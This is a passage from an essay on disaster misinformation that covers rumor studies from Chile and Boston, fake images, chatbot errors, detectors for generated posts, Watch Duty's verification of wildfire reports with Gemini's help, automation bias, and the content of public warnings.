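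Officials can also be wrong. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Twitter users reported a tsunami in the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao while the authorities still ignored it. The tsunami turned out to be one of the most devastating parts of the disaster. A volunteer map that waited for official confirmation would have left it out.

### False claims in Chile and Boston

The Chilean earthquake produced the best-known evidence that a crowd can sort true claims from false ones. *Twitter Under Crisis* (Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo, 2010) compared how confirmed news and false rumors spread on Twitter. A later paper by the same researchers, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete), gives the full counts, drawn from 4.7 million tweets from four days. The researchers chose seven claims that proved true and seven that proved false, removed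 identical retweets, and labeled by hand whether each remaining tweet affirmed, denied or questioned the claim.

For the true claims, 97 percent of the labeled tweets affirmed and 0.3 percent denied. For the false ones, 32 percent affirmed, 54 percent denied and 14 percent questioned. That looks like a useful warning signal, but it varies greatly from rumor to rumor:

| False claim | Affirmed | Denied | Questioned |
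|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 27 |
| Looting in some districts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 20 |
| Villarrica volcano active | 55 | 79 | 76 |
| Vessel *Huáscar* missing | 54 | 66 | 63 |
| Large water tower broken in Rancagua | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| Footballer's cousin among the victims | 44 | 34 | 2 |
| Death of the artist Ricardo Arjona | 24 | 12 | 8 |

The Valparaíso rumor accounts for 605 of the 836 denials of false claims. Without it, tweets affirming false claims outnumber denials by 457 to 231. The looting rumor is more worrying for anyone building a tool, because software that accepted claims with few denials would have accepted both this rumor and a true report of looting at a supermarket in Concepción. About 91 percent of tweets affirmed the rumor, compared with 99 percent for the true report.

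The crowd did better at supporting true claims. In the sample, 140 tweets affirmed the tsunami in Iloca and Duao, and none denied it. But the researchers chose claims that reliable sources had later settled, so the study leaves out claims that were never resolved. iRevolutions' *Veracity of Tweets During a Major Crisis* (2010) adds that the Chilean data did not cover deliberately planted rumors.

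Castillo and colleagues also trained software to predict which news topics people would find credible, using features such as links, question marks and the posters' past activity. Their best version was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common answer.

Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) reached a much less hopeful result in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, their study of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. They collected 10.6 million tweets over six days and, for each of three false rumors, counted the tweets that spread it and those that corrected it.

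The largest rumor began with a news report that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user wrote that the victim was a girl who had been running in the race. Within minutes, someone else deliberately added a photo of an unrelated girl. That tweet got only 33 retweets in the data, but other people rewrote the story, and it grew to 90,668 tweets, compared with 2,046 corrections, a ratio of 44 to 1.

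Another rumor blamed the bombing on the US government. 3,793 tweets spread it and 212 corrected it, a ratio of 18 to 1. The people correcting it mostly talked among themselves, and the rumor came back even after police had identified the bombers. The third rumor named a missing student as a suspect. In the middle of the night, tweets repeating it jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690. The final ratio of tweets spreading it to tweets correcting it was about 5 to 1, and the rumor ended within hours of the FBI naming the real suspects.

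Shibutani's theory explains the difference between the last two rumors fairly well. People wanted to know who the suspects were, and the FBI told them. Those who believed the government had staged the attack had no reason to accept the FBI's answer.

Starbird and colleagues contrast their ratio of 44 false tweets to each correction with a ratio of about 1 to 1 in Chile, but the Chilean team removed identical retweets, while the Boston team counted every copy. The Boston team examined 93,353 tweets about the story of the girl, of which only 3,275 were distinct. If people copied the false versions more often than the corrections, the difference in counting explains some of the gap between the studies.

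Counting copies is more useful for estimating how many people saw a claim, though the estimate is still rough. *How Information Snowballs*, a study of rumors during the Sydney hostage crisis, argues that researchers also need to measure audience size. One post from an account with a million followers can reach more people than a thousand posts from accounts with a hundred followers each.

The kind of event probably also affects how much of what spreads is true, because some rumors are easier to check than others. Castillo and colleagues found that a large majority of the news on Twitter after the Chilean earthquake was true. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013), another team classified 29 percent of tweets in Boston as rumors and fake content and only 20 percent as accurate facts, with opinions making up most of the rest. Thousands of people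 in Rancagua could look at the water tower, whereas hardly anyone on Twitter could check the name of a suspect on the run.

### How people correct themselves and one another

Corrections lose much of their value if they arrive late. Starbird and colleagues cite earlier research in which half of all retweets came within an hour of the original tweet and three-quarters within a day. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015) mentions a study of the 2011 riots in England that found that Twitter users corrected false rumors, though sometimes slowly. Even a prompt correction may be ignored. According to research cited in *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020), 51.9 percent of the re-shares of false rumors came after someone had posted a debunking comment.

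According to the same paper, corrections are more effective when they are repeated, when people are warned as they first see the claim, and when the correction offers another explanation. The last of these fits Shibutani's theory. If a queue of cars starts a rumor that a bridge is closed, saying only that the bridge is open leaves people wondering why the cars are there. Adding that the queue is for the gas station answers the question that started the rumor.

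In *A Closer Look at the Self-Correcting Crowd*, Arif, Robinson and colleagues (2017) studied people who make corrections. They analyzed posts from two crises and interviewed 15 of the people who wrote them, including some who had corrected themselves and others who had corrected somebody else. The interviewees' choices depended partly on who they thought was responsible for checking a claim and who they imagined was reading.

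A person who has posted something false can delete it, post a correction, or do both. Deleting it prevents new readers from seeing that post, but earlier readers never learn that it was wrong. A correction alone may reach some of them, but it leaves the original in circulation. Deletion also has a drawback for volunteer tools, since a tool that has already copied the post may keep showing the claim on its map after the author has withdrawn it.

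Public criticism makes deletion more likely. On X (formerly Twitter), users can write notes on misleading posts, which become public if enough other users rate them helpful. Authors were 32 percent more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes stayed private, according to beSpacific's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* For example, if authors would otherwise delete 10 posts in 100, they would delete about 13 with public notes. The University of Rochester, where one of the researchers works, reports that authors mainly worry about their reputation.

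*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no clear drop in later misleading posts by people who had received a fact-checking note. Higher-quality notes were no more effective. Accounts with the most misleading earlier posts became more active after their first correction.

Corrections can also be wrong. *The Power of the Crowd* reports that corrections lower people's belief in false claims, but that mistaken ones also lower belief in true news. If a volunteer had marked the reports from Iloca as false because officials had not confirmed them, some residents might have stayed on the beach.

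Crowds do correct false claims, but too unevenly for a tool to depend on them. Correction works best when many people can see what a claim describes or when a trusted source settles the matter quickly, but volunteers usually need help most when neither condition holds.

### Fake pictures before and after image generators

Fake disaster pictures spread widely long before AI could generate them. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, people shared a picture of a shark swimming through a flooded street and a doctored view of a storm over New York. In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues found eight fake images shared across 10,350 tweets, 86 percent of which were retweets. Thirty of the more than 10,000 users were the source of 90 percent of the retweets.

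The pictures circulated for about 12 hours before sharing suddenly surged. Only 11 percent of the retweet links were between people who already followed each other, so most people probably found the images through searches or lists of trending topics. Correcting the thirty most influential users early might therefore have achieved more than correcting thousands of others, but nobody could have identified those thirty in advance.

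The researchers also built software that distinguished tweets with fake images from tweets with real ones with 97 percent accuracy. They warn that the accuracy may be this high because many of the tweets were near copies of one another, so the software could learn from one retweet and then recognize the next. When it used only information about the users, its accuracy fell to between 53 and 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

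*Faking Sandy* states that the images caused panic and chaos, but its data only show how often people shared them, and plenty of people share a picture of a shark in the street because it is funny. Research on a more dangerous rumor has the same gap. During Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, a rumor spread that shelters were checking people's immigration status. *Misinformation debunking and cross-platform information sharing* analyzed 12,900 tweets about it. A family that believed the rumor might have stayed in a flooding house, but we can't learn from tweets how many did.

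Jun Zhuang, an engineer at the University at Buffalo who studied social media in disasters, concluded that the public is "not very good at differentiating truth from rumor" (Price, 2018, *How Rumors Spread on Social Media During Weather Disasters*). Image generators have made this harder, and their images have appeared during most large disasters since 2024.

After Hurricane Helene struck the southeastern United States in autumn 2024, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy spread widely. One Republican party official who had shared it left it up after learning it was fake, because she thought it stood for real suffering. In January 2025, fake images showed the Hollywood sign burning during the Los Angeles fires. Generated videos of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica that October included scenes of sharks in a hotel pool. People saw and shared these images and videos, but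 that doesn't show that anyone changed their plans because of them.

A minor case from England offers better evidence of an effect. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in Lancashire, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which manages the tracks, stopped trains until it had checked the bridge. The bridge was fine, but 32 trains ran late. Stopping the trains was the right decision because the picture might have been real. Unlike the shark, the bridge picture concerned a named place and reached an organization with a duty to act.

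Some of the most serious documented effects came from rumors that did not require AI. After Helene, people claimed that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency was withholding aid. In October 2024 the agency paused door-to-door visits in part of North Carolina after reports of threats, and officers arrested an armed man who said he had believed such claims. During the Texas floods of July 2025, a local news site retracted a report that rescuers had found two girls alive in a tree. The joke entries for politicians in the Venezuelan registry didn't require AI either.

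Generated content hasn't replaced ordinary rumor. It helps hoaxers mainly because it can be specific. In 2012, faking damage to a particular bridge took some skill and an hour or two, whereas now a hoaxer only has to type a sentence. A language model can also imitate the style of an official release, which made a rumor more believable in the kidnapping case. Once people know that such fakes exist, they may dismiss a real photo of a collapsed building.

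### Asking a chatbot what is happening

A chatbot can spread a false claim even if nobody intends to deceive. A model's training ends months before a new disaster, so it has to search for current information. In the first hours, it may find only a few social media posts about the disaster and many well-written pages about an earlier earthquake in the same region.

The largest measurement of errors in chatbot answers concerns news in general. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31 percent, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20 percent. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are probably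 too high for current ones. But most of the questions were easier than a disaster question such as "Which shelter near me has room?"

Chatbots can also give inconsistent answers during fast-moving events. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined how Grok, the chatbot built into X, answered questions about the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Grok gave conflicting answers about whether the damage shown in an AI-generated video of a bombed airport was real, occasionally within the same minute.

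Chatbots change the situation Shibutani described because they can supply an answer when there is no news. A person who would have asked somebody else after a neighbor said "I don't know" may stop searching after a chatbot gives a fluent guess. The exchange is also private, so no better-informed neighbor can correct the guess.

### Can software recognize machine-written posts?

A volunteer team might hope to filter out generated posts before they reach its map. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested whether detectors can do this, using 3,000 real posts from nine disasters. They made three versions of each post: the original with its spelling and grammar corrected by a model, a new post that a model wrote from the same facts, and that new post with added emotion. A good detector should flag both versions of the new post but not the original or its corrected version.

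The researchers tried 14 combinations of detection method and language model. Their main measure was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written post a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the 14 combinations scored between 0.402 and 0.517. When they set the detectors to raise few false alarms, the best one caught 3.6 percent of the machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of the human ones.

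If 500 of 10,000 incoming posts were machine-written, that detector would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 520 human posts. Only about 3 percent of the flagged posts would be machine-written, compared with 5 percent of all posts, so volunteers would find machine-written posts slightly more often by picking at random.

Another detector, made for social media, scored 0.521 as released and 0.817 after Zhou and Zhan retrained part of it on disaster posts. But a simple program that looked only at length, hashtags, links and a few other surface features scored 0.784 at telling original human posts from factual machine-written ones. When the researchers removed such features, a retrained detector's score on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. It had mostly learned to tell the test posts apart by their format, which a hoaxer could easily copy.

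The detectors and the generator both relied on fairly small open models. Stronger models might detect more, but hoaxers can use stronger models too, and a post of twenty words contains little evidence of who wrote it.

Even a detector that identified every machine-written post would not show which posts are true. Zhou and Zhan point out that a person can write a false rumor and a model can restate an official warning accurately. A survivor may also use a model to translate a call for help. A filter that rejected machine-written posts would discard that call and keep the false rumor about the girl in the marathon. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has independent evidence for the claim, which the next section covers.

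### How a well-meant tool can amplify a rumor

Volunteers can make a doubtful claim look like a fact without anyone lying. Suppose someone in a flooded town posts, "My cousin heard the river bridge might be closed, does anyone know?" A volunteer map that collects posts mentioning roads and bridges then includes this one.

Next, a language model turns the post into a database entry. The form has boxes only for a place and a status, so the model enters "river bridge" and "closed" and leaves out the cousin, the "might" and the question mark. Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2016), in *Could This Be True?*, classified the different ways people expressed uncertainty in six online rumors. A form with only "open" and "closed" removes all of them. Adding a box for "how the writer knows" would keep some of this information, if the model filled it in reliably.

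The map then shows a red marker on the bridge, identical to the marker for a road that a volunteer has seen under water in person. Even a careful reader can't tell the difference unless the map links to the original post.

Now people cite the map. A resident posts that the bridge is closed, and a local news site includes it in a list of closures, which gives the claim a more respectable source than it had before. Silverman's *Lies, Damn Lies, Viral Content* analyzed more than 1,500 articles about over 100 online rumors from late 2014 and concluded that online media frequently promoted misinformation to attract traffic. In a disaster, a rushed journalist with good intentions could spread misinformation too.

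Finally, the tool collects the new posts and the news article. If it received twelve of them, it would now hold thirteen reports of a closed bridge that all go back to one person's question, and it might change the marker from "reported" to "confirmed."

Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a bridge is closed, and people are three times as likely to report a closure when it is closed as when it is open. One report raises the chance to 25 percent. Five independent reports raise it to 96 percent, because each one triples the odds. If the other four only repeat the first, the chance stays at 25 percent.

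Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because people rewrite what they pass on. The false story of the girl in Boston appeared in many differently worded tweets. A tool that required three differently worded reports would quickly have accepted it. Language models make rewording easy, so a hoaxer could use one to produce a cluster of false rescue requests. Zhou and Zhan warn that such requests could divert boats or medical teams.

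Sharing data between tools makes the loop harder to see. A second map might import the closure from the first and publish it under its own name, and the first might then count the second as another source. The identifiers in the People Finder Interchange Format prevent this for missing-person records, as long as every site keeps them. They don't prevent it once somebody retells the information in a new post.

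The loop can also defeat a safeguard against stale information. If a map removes entries that nobody has confirmed for 48 hours, each repeated post resets the clock. This can also happen with a claim that was once true, for example if the bridge closed for an hour on Monday and people are still sharing the news on Wednesday. *Fighting Disaster Misinformation in Latin America* (Flores-Saviaga and Savage, 2020) found that outdated information was a big enough problem after Mexico's 2017 earthquake that people developed their own ways of dealing with it.

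Even a correct denial may not remove the marker. If the highway agency posts that the bridge is open, the tool has one report that it is open and thirteen that it is closed. Software that goes by the majority will keep the bridge marked as closed and send ambulances on a longer route.

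## Checking reports before publishing them

A volunteer could have kept the false bridge closure off the map by looking at a traffic camera. Verification means checking a report against independent evidence before acting on or publishing it. This can take several minutes per report, and the people who could do it are busiest when reports are arriving fastest.

Watch Duty, an American nonprofit, has built its service around verification. Its free app tracks wildfires and, since June 2026, floods. John Mills, a software engineer, founded it in 2021 after a fire burned near his Northern California home and he received no official alert. He had been relying on volunteers who posted on social media what they heard on emergency radio, so he recruited some of them. By June 2026 the app had more than 20 million users and about 300 volunteers, according to an AP story in Newsday (2026).

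### From a radio call to an alert

Many of the listeners are retired dispatchers, firefighters or radio hobbyists. According to Watch Duty's *Help Protect Communities*, applicants go through a panel interview and a background check, then train in the organization's procedures and rules. They don't need experience with radio scanners, and they set their own hours. Every reporter starts as a volunteer. Liam Winstead, now on the staff, was in high school when he began posting about fires near San Diego, and Watch Duty recruited him after seeing his posts.

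An alert usually starts when software detects the tones that call out a fire crew, or when a camera system recognizes smoke. The software then posts the location in a Slack channel for that region. Reporters listen to the radio and check cameras, satellite data and official announcements. Watch Duty says the team waits for a report from crews at the scene and notifies the public if it sees a threat to life or property.

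KPBS's *Watch Duty app is revolutionizing how residents, firefighters stay updated on wildfires* (2025) describes how Winstead handled one such case, a possible grass fire near a shopping mall in Carlsbad, California. He searched the lookout cameras for smoke and a traffic map for slowdowns while listening to a different radio feed in each ear. After he and a volunteer colleague confirmed that the fire was real and threatened residents, he sent an alert to more than half a million phones.

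These checks work well together because they fail for different reasons. A camera may point the wrong way and traffic may slow because of a crash, but neither depends on what the 911 caller believed. The dispatch is based on the call, so it shows only that somebody reported a fire. The crew's first report from the scene is much stronger evidence.

Having a second person check a report also helps, though perhaps less than having a second type of evidence, because two people who hear the same garbled street name may make the same mistake. Watch Duty's *Code of Conduct* requires reporters to discuss all information on an internal messaging system before publishing it, but doesn't specify how many people must agree.

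Checking reports has not made Watch Duty slow. Slack, whose software Watch Duty uses, describes a fire for which the app sent its first notification after 5 minutes and the sheriff's department sent its only one after 46. That is one case, chosen by a supplier, and the sheriff's message was an evacuation order, which takes more deliberation than telling people that a fire exists.

### What reporters may publish

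The code bans hearsay and speculation. Information has to come from a source such as a radio transmission, a firefighter, a sheriff or a fire agency's publication, and figures for how much of a fire is contained must be official. Reporters may not add opinions or publish victims' names, license plates or any address except that of the incident.

Reporters don't use news stories either, "because we can't verify where that comes from," Adam Johnson, a regional captain, told Aspen Public Radio's *Watch Duty* (2025). This rule guards against treating a rumor as confirmed because a news article repeated it. Residents can send in tips, but Watch Duty does not publish incident information based solely on an unverified post or a report from the public. Updates taken from the radio carry the words "per scanner traffic" so readers know where the information came from.

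Some entries appear without a human check. Data from official systems can create or update an incident automatically, and users see a note that no reporter is actively monitoring it. That seems a reasonable compromise if people read the note.

These rules suit wildfires better than many other problems. Watch Duty tracked more than 12,000 fires in 2023, or about 33 a day, according to Government Technology's *Popular Wildfire App Highlights the Radio Encryption Dilemma*. Each fire may concern thousands of people, so ten minutes of checking can help all of them, while the same time spent on one entry in a missing-persons registry helps one family. The Venezuelan registries had tens of thousands of entries. Volunteers can also listen to fire crews on the radio all day, but there is no similar broadcast of hospital patients' names.

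Relying on agencies also has a cost when residents notice a danger first, as they did with the 2010 tsunami in Chile.

### Errors and criticism

In June 2022, during the Roblar Fire in Sonoma County, Watch Duty reported the death of a civilian who had tried to stop the fire with a small loader. In a forum thread, *Watch Duty Org Looking for Scanner Help in WA, OR, CO*, a user called the alert "completely inappropriate" and complained that nobody had answered an earlier objection. Someone replying for Watch Duty expressed regret and said that the organization had immediately retracted the report in the app and on social media, but that the man had in fact died. The report therefore seems to have been true but wrong to publish, since his family might have learned of his death from a phone alert. The code needs a list of things to leave out because verification can't settle whether a true report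 should be published.

In its code, Watch Duty promises corrections and warns that it will remove reporters who break the rules. Mills told Masters of Scale, in *Watch Duty's toughest fire season yet*, that the team also reviews its work after every event and revises its procedures. These anecdotes and promises don't provide an error rate, but someone could estimate one by comparing a random sample of updates with the agencies' later records.

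Cal Fire, California's wildfire agency, told KPBS that apps relying on "unverified sources" risked spreading inaccurate information, and that people should not treat them as official. Watch Duty doesn't fit that description well, since much of its information comes from firefighters' radios. Still, a crew's first estimate of a fire's size may be wrong, and someone listening in hears only part of the conversation.

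The app also misses anything its reporters can't hear over the radio. Users in another forum thread, *Watch Duty*, warn that a fire deep in a national forest may be getting much worse while the app shows no change. Encryption could create similar gaps near cities. Brian Fennessy, the fire chief of Orange County, California, told Government Technology that his agency's radio traffic was encrypted and that reversing this was complicated and expensive.

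### The Los Angeles fires

In January 2025, fires around Los Angeles killed 31 people. More than 2.5 million people used Watch Duty to follow the fires that week, while about two dozen staff and over 100 volunteers collected and checked the information. In *Meet the small team behind the Watch Duty app*, a PBS report from that month, Sy and Lane put the team at about 15 paid staff and 200 volunteers. By either count, there were more than 10,000 users for every person on the team. A small team can serve that many users because the number of checks depends on how much is happening in the fires, not on how many people are reading.

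Matt Blea, who lived in Altadena, told AP that the Watch Duty app influenced him to leave sooner. He left with his wife and son that evening, before the fire destroyed their home. *Tales of the 2025 Los Angeles Fire* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users linked to Watch Duty more often than to any other site. It also noted that earlier research had not systematically analyzed the service. People in danger evidently found the app useful, but its popularity is weak evidence that its reports were accurate.

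During the fires, an official evacuation alert went to all 10 million residents of Los Angeles County, most of whom were in no danger. Watch Duty did not pass it on, and Mills credited human vetting, though that is his own account. Even official messages need checking, because software that automatically relayed county alerts would have repeated the error.

### Gemini and the radio

Watch Duty (2026) said in April that a major fire in Los Angeles County can require monitoring more than 20 radio frequencies at once. If each reporter follows two, as Winstead does, one such fire needs more than ten people. PagerDuty, another supplier, describes overnight shifts with perhaps four people on duty when fires start in several states.

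Google engineers spent six months at Watch Duty building a tool that uses Gemini, Google's language model, to transcribe radio traffic. Andersson and Chew (2026) announced on Google's blog on November 20, in *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster*, that the tool detects wildfire dispatches in under 30 seconds. EcoPortal's *Una herramienta de Google convierte las comunicaciones de emergencia en alertas* (2026) summarizes how it works. The developers used more than 20,000 hours of old recordings. The tool removes static, translates firefighters' jargon into plain, searchable text, and alerts reporters to possible fires, including in areas where Watch Duty had no other automatic way to detect a dispatch. Volunteers' satisfaction with their radio transcription tools rose from 35.3 to 92.3 percent.

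Google is describing its own product, and it has given Watch Duty $2 million. The 30 seconds are how long it takes for a signal to reach a reporter, and the public alert comes later, after the checks. The satisfaction figures may come from very few people, since 6 out of 17 is 35.3 percent and 12 out of 13 is 92.3 percent, though larger surveys could give the same percentages. It would be more useful to know how often the tool misses a dispatch or gets a place name wrong.

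A person still decides what to publish. Mills said he did not want AI doing the analysis because other apps have failed to distinguish emergency services' radio training exercises from real events and have broadcast them as real. Accurate transcription doesn't prevent this error, since the radio traffic in a drill can describe a fire that doesn't exist.

But Mills also wants the AI to help reporters "listen to what is important and ignore what is not". This gives the model some influence over what the public learns, because reporters can't check a fire they haven't noticed. If the tool catches 80 percent of dispatches, that is a large gain on a channel nobody used to monitor, but a loss on one where a person used to catch 95 percent and has stopped listening. Watch Duty could measure how much the tool misses by having people listen to a few randomly chosen channels in full and comparing their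 notes with the tool's.

Watch Duty also uses Gemini to pick out key facts from agencies' emails and PDFs and to find users' photos that show smoke or fire. Owners of Ring home cameras can share still images with Watch Duty during a nearby fire. An AI filter removes pictures with people in them, and staff approve every image before the public sees it.

### How volunteers divide the work

Most volunteer groups have no paid staff to approve anything. In *Designing for the Deluge*, Cobb, McCarthy and colleagues (2014) interviewed six emergency professionals and three digital volunteers about how they monitor social media in a crisis. The volunteers worked in groups of three to 15 active members, who were usually far apart. Some groups had a hierarchy, and others tried to do without one.

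The researchers derived five typical roles from the interviews. A team leader decides what to monitor, arranges shifts, watches for exhaustion and deals with officials. Experienced members often teach newcomers, who may struggle with the tools and the emotional strain. People who know the area or its language take on tasks that others can't. "Free agents" move between teams and bring what they have learned. One person may fill several roles, and members sometimes choose their own tasks.

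The researchers recruited the nine participants through a Twitter hashtag for emergency managers. Most already knew one another online, and none was a newcomer. The study therefore describes how experienced teams see their work better than it describes how 50 strangers would see theirs after joining a chat group on the night of an earthquake.

When people change shifts and teams this often, they need a written record of each check. If a free agent phones a shelter, marks it "open" and leaves, the next volunteer can't tell whether the information came from the manager at noon or from a neighbor the day before. A useful entry gives the claim, its source, the evidence found, who checked it and when. A language model can fill in much of this from the team's chat, but somebody should still confirm that the phone call took place.

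Having more people check a report helps only if they can add new evidence. When several volunteers on MicroMappers agreed that a tweet reported a damaged building, their agreement showed that they had read the tweet the same way, not that the building was damaged. Verificado19S, a volunteer group formed after the September 2017 earthquake in Mexico, relied on people at collapsed buildings and collection centers to confirm what each place needed, and put times on the information it published.

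### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose 100 volunteers are working at once and each checks one report every five minutes. Together they clear 1,200 reports an hour. If 3,000 an hour arrive at the peak, the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour.

After five hours, 9,000 reports are waiting. If the volunteers take them in order, the last one waits seven and a half hours, by which time a request for a boat may be useless. Even if arrivals then drop to 600 an hour, the team needs another 15 hours to catch up. If two people checked every report, capacity would fall to 600 an hour and the backlog would grow faster, by 2,400 an hour. To keep up by recruitment alone, the team would need 250 volunteers at a time, or 1,000 people a day in six-hour shifts.

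A team could turn away the 60 percent of reports that exceed its capacity, for example by requiring an exact location and a phone number. Watch Duty's rules are a strict version of this. Such a requirement would be harsh for requests from the public, since Molek and colleagues found that most urgent requests contained very few details. A frightened person on a roof would likely be turned away, and a hoaxer could still easily use a language model to supply an address and a plausible story.

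Triage by consequence means first checking the reports that would do the most harm if the team got them wrong. Sorting all 3,000 reports at ten seconds each would occupy about eight volunteers for an hour, and the others could still make around 1,100 checks in that time. If 300 reports concern matters such as evacuation routes and trapped people, the team can spend 15 minutes on each. That takes as long as 900 ordinary checks and leaves 200 for the other 2,700 reports. A wrong entry about donated socks will probably get through, but it would do much less harm than one that sends an ambulance to a closed bridge.

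How much evidence the team requires should also depend on the harm a mistake would do. If withholding a true report would do 19 times as much harm as publishing a false one, publishing does less expected harm once the report is more than 5 percent likely to be true. A tsunami report from a beach might qualify, because a false alarm would mostly just make people walk uphill unnecessarily. A report accusing a named person of looting would not, because a false accusation could get someone attacked.

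The team can also publish unverified reports and label them "unverified". The ONA code for journalists who use material from the public includes being transparent about its verification status. Labels take almost no volunteer time, but they leave the checking to readers, who may have a weak signal and no way to do it. They also tend to disappear when someone copies the report. A label such as "One resident, by text, 2:10 p.m., not checked" is more helpful than "unverified" because readers can judge how old and how direct the report is.

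A language model can do part of each check in advance by grouping copies of the same report, finding the location on a map, looking for agency notices and putting the evidence on one screen. If this cut the time per check from five minutes to two, each volunteer could do 30 an hour, and 100 volunteers could check all 3,000 reports in an hour.

By that calculation, machine pre-checks look like the most attractive of these remedies, but it assumes that a two-minute check with the model's help is as good as a five-minute check without it. I would start with triage, label the reports the team can't get to, and use the model to gather evidence for the high-stakes checks before using it to speed up the rest.

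### Whether the approver is still checking

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its suggestions and stop looking for other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task and gave some of the students an automated aid that was usually right. Students without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events the aid failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

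Adding a second person may not prevent these errors. In a follow-up study in 2000, two-person crews followed the aid's wrong advice, and overlooked what it had missed, as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

Experience somewhat protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Although none of these experiments involved disaster volunteers and the radiologists had no emergency to deal with, a volunteer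 on a first night shift has less training than any of the radiologists.

Suppose a model marks 3,000 reports as true each hour, and 5 percent of them, or 150, are false. Approvers who check carefully might catch 90 percent of the false reports and publish 15, while those who mostly trust the model might catch 30 percent and publish 105. In both cases, the log would show that a person had approved every published report.

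The pace of approvals can show whether approvers are checking reports. If confirming that a shelter is open takes a two-minute phone call, someone who approves four shelters a minute isn't making the calls. A team can also add reports it knows are false to the queue and block them from being published. If approvers catch only eight out of 20, the review is weak. This test takes about 40 minutes of volunteer time.

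The screen can also encourage real checking by showing volunteers the original message and the evidence first, and revealing the model's verdict only after they have recorded a judgment. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for reports with serious consequences. It also doesn't cover reports that the model has already filtered out, which need a separate spot check.

Tired people probably rely on the AI tool most. Some Watch Duty reporters stayed awake for 24 hours or more during the Los Angeles fires, and in August 2026 Mills said some staff were working up to 16 hours a day, six days a week. He was hiring more people and trying to shorten staff hours. A volunteer group that can't hire can still limit how many reports each person may approve in an hour and, when the queue grows, publish the rest labeled as unchecked.

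## Warnings and advice written by language models

After volunteers confirm that a river is flooding, they still have to persuade the people downstream to leave. Researchers have studied public warnings for more than 70 years, and many of their findings concern the message's content. A language model can write a clear warning in seconds. It can also write a calm, confident answer when it has no current information, which is harder to notice and may be more dangerous.

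### What a warning has to contain

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of emergency public warnings*, compiled findings from more than 200 studies of warnings and how people respond to them. Under their model, a warning should give its source, the hazard, the place, the time and what to do. A volunteer group might write: "Valle Alerta, a volunteer group: the river is over its banks at the Fifth Street bridge. Water may reach homes between the bridge and the market by 4 p.m. Walk uphill to the school now. Do not cross the bridge." This message is 210 characters long, and an official alert to US phones can have up to 360.

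Most people who get a warning don't act on it immediately. They first look outside, watch what the neighbors are doing and phone a relative. Researchers call this milling. *Developing a Community App for Disaster Actions* (Goodrich, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that milling delays protective action by minutes to hours. Milling is a sensible way to find out whether a warning is real, but in a flood there may not be time for it. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for more information and confirm it, probably because they had less left to look up.

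Official alerts often leave people with a lot to look up. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, examined 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022. Only 8.5 percent had all five contents, and authorities left out the source and the time most often. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026), in *Content Mapping*, removed each of the five in turn from alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effect of an omission depended on the hazard, so volunteers can't pick one content to drop from every warning.

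Jargon can make even a complete alert useless. PreventionWeb published a sample alert about an ammonia leak that reads in part, "All persons in ERZ must initiate SIP protocols immediately." SIP presumably stands for "shelter in place", meaning stay indoors, but few residents would know that. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), testimony to the US Congress, describes a study in which many people did not know what to do when they received an "evacuation warning" (get ready to leave) or an "evacuation order" (leave now).

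*The Warning Lexicon* (2023) provides standard statements about what each hazard can do and how people should protect themselves. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, tested messages built from it for five hazards, including blackouts and heavy snow. People understood these messages better, believed them more and felt more able to act on them than they did with alerts in the usual official style, even when those alerts were complete.

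The source is the hardest of the five for volunteers to supply. *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels*, by Sutton and Kuligowski, presents guidance developed with a panel of 17 people experienced in emergencies. One aim of the guidance is to make a message believable by using a known, trusted source, but few residents will have heard of Valle Alerta. The group shouldn't imitate an official alert, but it can add a photo of the bridge with the time, so that people can do some of their milling without leaving the message.

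### How well models write warnings

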